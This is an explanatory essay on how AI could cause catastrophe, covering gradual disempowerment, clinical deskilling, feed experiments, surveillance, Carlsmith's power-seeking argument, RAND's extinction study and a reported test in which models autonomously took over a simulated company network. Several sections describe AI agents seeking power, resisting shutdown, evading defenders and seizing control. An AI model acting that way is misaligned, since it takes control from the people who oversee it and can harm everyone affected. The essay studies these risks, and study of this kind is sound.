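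This account assumes the least agency of the three. Software that fakes videos, recognises faces or screens job applicants could do much of the damage even if people chose all of its goals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and caused by many actors rather than a single agent or event. Testing one model at a time would miss the problem, so much of the protection would have to come from managing how society uses AI.

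### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain more fully why a society might be unable to turn back. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they neglect people too badly.

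In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and the customer has money because somebody pays for their work too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to serve them. Strikes would lose their force, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens content.

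Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could compete with people at nearly all mental work. Companies that keep people in charge would lose business to those that don't. The same commercial pressure turns tools into agents. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would increase the need for AI to do those jobs.

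In the milder possible outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe one, absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI companies and systems outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires any AI system to seek power or conspire with others.

However, both require AI systems that can replace people almost everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues therefore show how an existential catastrophe might happen without a plot, but their account still depends on AI with very broad abilities. A large collection of specialised services, like the one Drexler imagined, could have those abilities without any single general system. But if the services were tools in Karnofsky's sense, institutions would still need people to carry out the work.

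### Whether people lose skills they stop using

People can become dependent on a tool long before it could replace them. AISafety.info's *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?* compares this to the owner of a self-driving car, who gets less practice at driving and then has to take over in an emergency. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

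*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the software.

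| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

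The researchers could not randomly assign doctors to work without the software, so other changes between the two periods may have affected the results. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme for bowel cancer, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, possibly in part because their initial rates were high by chance.

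With the software on, the doctors in the study found adenomas or cancer in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than before the software was introduced. This is harder to explain by lost skill alone, since randomised trials suggest that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier or searched less carefully even with the software on. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on whether the software helps as much as the trials suggested.

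*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills in only this one study. Researchers in Japan who followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 saw no sign of skill loss. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills through relying too much on AI. The survey does not show whether that worry is justified.

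Even if the Polish result is right, missing more small growths is far from a catastrophe. Lost skills could cause a catastrophe only if people in essential jobs lost them in many countries and the tools failed before anyone could relearn the work.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Social media feeds are the most familiar case of optimising for what is easy to measure. Companies rank posts largely by how likely users are to click, reply or keep reading, and train the ranking on billions of small choices by users. Researchers have tested the effects by changing what people see.

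In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic acts. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

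In a longer experiment, run in 2023 and reported in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the company's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

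This finding suggests that turning off a tool may not undo its effects, including gradual harm. It may also help explain an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no measurable change in polarisation. But that result also fits the simpler explanation that the usual ranking had little effect on polarisation.

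The measured effects are small, and none comes close to the collapse of a society. These experiments can't measure the full effect of feeds, because they change what a few thousand people see while politicians, newspapers and everyone else continue to respond to the usual ranking. A survey of the first drivers on Braess's link would have the same limitation. The total effect could be larger than the experiments suggest, or smaller if people's responses cancel out.

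### Rulers who need fewer people

Dictators depend on other people too. AISafety.info argues that a shortage of manpower now limits surveillance, policing and armies, and that automation could remove this limit. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, plus many informers. Yet that October, the police and soldiers sent to Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march past, and the regime fell within months.

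Software that recognises faces and reads messages could do much of a regime's surveillance with a far smaller staff. That would leave fewer employees who might warn a victim, leak a document or refuse an order. The change can come through many separate decisions that seem reasonable. For example, a city buys cameras to catch burglars, a bank checks faces to prevent fraud, and a later government connects the records.

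Watching people requires only narrow tools, with the ruler supplying the goal. A program can display a dissident's location, but officers still have to make the arrest, and they can refuse. Armed drones that found and pursued people by themselves would remove that check, but they would be agents to some degree. Tools can therefore greatly reduce the ruler's need for cooperation, but eliminating it would require systems that act on their own.

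Grey and Segerie classify AI surveillance that controls hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, and a regime that nobody could ever remove as an existential one. To become permanent, a regime would have to survive more than popular revolt, because dictatorships also end when their leaders quarrel, lose a war or fail to arrange a succession. Surveillance cameras do little to prevent any of these.

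### Whether societies would turn back

Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People argue about new technologies, organise against them and change the law. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly. Even so, he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict.

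Kulveit and colleagues reply to this objection that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that gain from replacing them can spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The historical cases give both sides some support. The machine breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička concedes, while the writers succeeded because the studios still needed them. This suggests resistance works best before replacement has gone far.

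Christiano replies that countries that hold back will fall behind economically and militarily. That is a serious disadvantage, but a country can grow more slowly than its rivals and remain rich and independent. It would also avoid some of the harm it held back to prevent.

Another objection is that people adapt. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology has improved so much that they don't need to. Patients are better off, but the old skill has not come back, so doctors depend more on the equipment. Hospitals could guard against equipment failure by keeping some surgeons practiced in open surgery, but they would have to start before the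 last people who could teach it retired.

Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* accepts that people may lose their judgement by handing decisions to algorithms, but concludes that "the human species will survive such losses". The 2023 essay's claim that AI can't plan is out of date, but its conclusion is still reasonable for tools that leave people to carry out the actions. A society of poor decision-makers could be worse off in many ways without dying out or losing the ability to recover.

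The case for an existential catastrophe is weakest in its claim that the loss of human influence would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" because votes, strikes and spending power would all weaken together. That is a good reason to expect reversal to become harder, but it doesn't show that reversal would be impossible. They also point out that nobody has seen a society that could do without human labour, so there is no direct historical test.

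In Braess's city, the council can close the link whenever it likes, because it doesn't need the link to send out workers with barriers. A society that relies on tools can likewise stop using them, as long as enough people remember how to do the work. The council would lose its ability to close the link if AI systems made all its decisions and controlled the machines that put up the barriers.

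## What intelligence and agency add to the danger

Many researchers think the worst outcomes from AI would come from systems that resist being stopped and are capable enough to succeed. On this view, accidents, misuse and gradual harm may be terrible, but people would usually notice the damage and limit it before it became permanent.

### Passive and adversarial hazards

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares losing control of an AI agent with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination from a damaged reactor is hard to contain and clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An agent whose goals conflict with people's might resist efforts to contain it, and might plan better than the people trying to do so.

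Money, computers and freedom of action help with almost any goal, and a system can't pursue its goal after someone switches it off. An agent that takes this into account when it plans has a reason to gain power and keep it, whatever its goal is and even if it hates no one.

Some invented numbers show how much difference resistance makes. Suppose that each attempt to contain a hazard has a 50 per cent chance of working. If the hazard is passive and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is

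0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

If the hazard is an agent that can prevent all later attempts once it survives the first, the chance of containing it is 0.5. People are equally good at containment in both cases, but they get only one try against the agent. Regulators did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, but they could still ground it after the second because the software did nothing to stop them.

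Carlsmith concludes that a system that doesn't seek power may do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and that it won't defend that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain it before the damage became existential.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The systems that worry Carlsmith have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
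- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
- **Strategic awareness.** The model it plans with is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power, for example what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

AlphaGo plans in this sense, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of self-driving cars, whose models cover little beyond the road. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't planning either, unless it chooses what to write in order to promote some objective.

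General intelligence is not on the list. Carlsmith deliberately sets a lower standard than human-level AI, so a system could qualify with a few powerful skills. It could also consist of many smaller systems, none of which plans by itself. A system that can only answer questions can still be a planner, so his argument gives little support to the claim that this limit makes a system safe. But strategic awareness requires fairly broad knowledge of people and institutions, which a protein-design model or a plant controller doesn't have.

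Meeting the conditions doesn't make disaster certain. Carlsmith divides the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

The steps are that (1) such systems become feasible to build, (2) people have strong incentives to build them, (3) safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, (4) some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage, (5) this grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power, and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith called his overall estimate of about 5 per cent highly unstable, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. The fifth step is the most relevant to containment, and he gave it a probability of 0.4. Even after AI agents had done $1 trillion of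 damage, he thought it more likely than not that they would fall short of disempowering humanity.

### Hazards with human defenders

Even a passive hazard can be hard to reduce when people benefit from it. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50 per cent higher than in 1992, when governments signed a treaty to prevent dangerous climate change. Companies and voters who depended on fossil fuels resisted the remedies. An AI system that makes money for its owners could have defenders too. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this in their account of gradual disempowerment, in which companies lobby to keep the systems that replaced their workers.

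Some hazards also fall between passive and adversarial. Carlsmith says pathogens and computer viruses are closer to an AI agent than nuclear contamination is, because they copy themselves, though he says they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. A virus can't plan to evade a vaccine, but variants that happen to evade it spread further, so doctors may have to keep changing the vaccine as if they were responding to an opponent.

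A person who uses AI as a weapon is fully adversarial, even if the AI isn't. Carlsmith sets this case aside because his claim is about AI behaviour that nobody intended.

### Why extinction is harder than catastrophe

Even an agent trying to kill everyone would find it very difficult. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic work on the subject, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

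In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would try. A disaster that left survivors didn't count, even if society collapsed.

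Nuclear weapons failed the test. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Pathogens came closer, because the team judged that a combination of them could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would also isolate themselves, so the AI would have to infect them or kill them in another way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that the team couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk,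 but couldn't rule it out.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move as far as the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute. A government with a large chemical industry could presumably make the gases without AI.

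The team also considered combinations of threats. If nuclear strikes hit the places where people had survived an epidemic, the pathogen would not need to be as lethal. A small surviving population might also die out later in a natural disaster that a larger one would have withstood.

In Vermeer's account, none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things to carry one out:

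1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The first three correspond roughly to LawZero's three pillars of goals, affordances and intelligence. The fourth has no counterpart in LawZero's account or in Carlsmith's. Power stations and data centres need workers, so an AI that killed most people would soon lose its electricity while isolated survivors were still alive. Until robots can do that work, this dependence gives people some protection even against a very intelligent agent. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could build a system with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

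A person could supply the objective, as in other kinds of misuse. But very few people want everyone dead, including themselves, and those few would have to keep hunting survivors after their own society had collapsed. It is therefore much less plausible that a person with a capable tool would cause extinction than a catastrophe short of it.

### Taking control without killing everyone

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, argues that Vermeer's team looked at the wrong danger. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. After the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, the Netherlands surrendered, and it had 9 million inhabitants. The deaths came to

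1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01 per cent

of the population. An AI that took control in this way could bring about extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

The reply is right that humanity could lose its future without a massacre, and the RAND study excluded that possibility by design. But the Dutch figure makes taking control look easier than it was. The bombing worked because a German army had already invaded and could occupy the country. The occupiers then relied on officials and police who followed orders. An AI would need substitutes for the army, the officials and the police. The occupation also ended after five years, when armies from elsewhere defeated Germany, whereas an existential catastrophe requires permanent control.

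The Observatory also objects that RAND's team considered only three methods, although a system much more intelligent than people might find others. This objection fairly limits what the study can establish, but it also makes the Observatory's own position hard to test. The Observatory concedes in its reply that people's judgements about AI extinction depend on which scenarios they find plausible.

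### Whether intelligence brings power

Sienicki and Sienicki reject the inference that advanced intelligence leads directly to extinction. They treat intelligence separately from access, resources and coordination, because a highly intelligent system can still lack money, machines and people to carry out its plans. They also think a system can be dangerous without surpassing people at everything, since a limited one can be very hard to control if it is used on a large scale or connected to important decisions.

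They set out the route through a catastrophe as a chain:

hazard → effects in the world → spread → failure to stop it → catastrophe → failure to recover → existential outcome.

Each step in the chain needs its own explanation. A passive hazard may explain the first few steps, but people's failure to stop it and their failure to recover would each need a separate explanation. A single agent that disabled defences and kept survivors from rebuilding would explain both failures. Agency therefore makes the whole chain more plausible, though each step could still fail.

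Sienicki and Sienicki also compare what AI systems can do with people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have margin to spare, but even a constant gap may already be unsafe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University go further in playing down intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have hardly changed, but knowledge and tools now let people alter the climate, which their distant ancestors couldn't do. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect people and organisations to stay in control by limiting what they allow AI systems to do, and expect this supervision to become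 a growing share of human work.

Their distinction explains why a plant controller, which can operate valves, is more dangerous than a chess engine. The missile-warning computers of 1980 had power without any intelligence. But their confidence about control depends on people deciding how much power a system gets. Carlsmith lists hacking and persuasion because a capable system could use them to gain power that nobody gave it. Companies have also been quick to give AI systems power, as the rapid spread of AI agents shows.

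*AI is not normal technology* criticizes a different part of the argument. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual impact that AI is continuous with earlier technologies and therefore normal. That inference would be invalid, since a technology can spread slowly at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it, but this doesn't show that AI is such a technology.

### What autonomy added in a simulated network

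Hacking is now the clearest test of whether a system can take power that nobody gave it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. In April, the institute had reported that a model had, for the first time, completed an easier simulation of a small and weakly defended network.

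The new network, called Zero Energy, was harder. The AI Security Institute's accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the network's design had gone through a security review and that the testers had planted no way in, so the models had to find one. According to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), they carried out original security research, which the institute had not seen before.

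GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 worth of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The paper also reports that the task was easier because the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

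The testers still supplied the goal. The models did the planning and the work, which attackers once had to do themselves or hire others to do. This weakens one limit on misuse, which is that a person can direct only so many machines at once. If every run cost $50, a thousand runs would cost $50,000, less than many security engineers earn in a year.

OpenAI includes autonomy in its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High". A model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Neither criterion requires the model to have chosen the goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

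Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, judged that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Its average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent of the kind Carlsmith fears would also have to hide from people looking for it, which the AI Security Institute's simulation did not require because nobody was looking. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, barely more than the older model's 51.

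### The five routes compared

More intelligence reduces some dangers and increases others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* separates harms that arise when AI fails at something people want from harms that arise when it succeeds at something they don't want. A missile-warning system that interpreted its sensors better would cause fewer false alarms, but a better protein-design model would be more useful to a poisoner.

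The table lists what each route requires of the system and of the people around it. The last column gives the largest harm the evidence supports, which is often smaller than the largest harm someone has argued for.

| Route | Generality | Goals in the system | Access | What people do | Largest harm supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | One task is enough | None | Direct control, or staff with standing orders | Connect it to something destructive and fail to stop it | Nuclear war, if forces acted on a false warning |
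| Misuse | Little for design tools, more for advising novices | None | Its user | Supply the aim, the materials and much of the work | A serious attack; a pandemic is plausible but undemonstrated |
| Answers that change events | Little | At most, a tendency to favour answers that score well | Its readers | Believe the answer and act on it | A bank failure, in a mathematical example |
| Tools turned into agents | Broad | Set by users or created by training | Email, code and networks | Set a task and grant access | Serious cyberattacks; permanent loss of control rests on argument |
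| Gradual reliance | Little for lost skills, broad for replacing workers | None in the mildest versions | Everyday use by many institutions | Keep relying on it | Lost skills and small shifts in opinion; permanent disempowerment rests on argument |

A narrow system without goals comes closest to causing a catastrophe when it sets off something that multiplies its effect, such as a nuclear arsenal or a contagious disease. But the most developed accounts of permanent loss of control, Carlsmith's and that of Kulveit and colleagues, both depend on systems with broad or very powerful abilities. Only Carlsmith's also requires a system that seeks power.

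### Disagreements about harms and about facts

The two sides disagree partly about which harms count. Carlsmith says that power-seeking AI is only one of several reasons to worry. Someone who thinks a faulty warning system could start a nuclear war can agree with everything he says about extinction. Under the RAND study's definition, a war that killed billions would not count as extinction, whereas the Existential Risk Observatory thinks a bloodless takeover could be the worst outcome of all. People who define catastrophe differently can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether AI needs agency to be dangerous.

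The choice of definition matters less for some precautions, because they would limit the damage whether it began with an AI agent, a criminal or a broken circuit. For example, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new epidemics.

Other disagreements are about facts. Carlsmith expects people to correct harm from systems that don't resist, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep people from correcting it. Engineers and regulators fixed the causes of most accidents with automated systems once they understood them, but governments have understood climate change for decades without stopping it. The difference seems to depend on how many people gain from whatever causes the harm, and a great many would gain from capable AI.

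The two sides also disagree about how much power a capable AI system could gain without anyone granting it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary security measures and limits on access to hold. The takeover of Zero Energy is evidence against relying on a carefully designed network alone, but it gives little evidence about a network with people defending it. The AI Security Institute could get much better evidence of how an AI agent would fare against human defenders by repeating the test with a security team on duty and without the head start.
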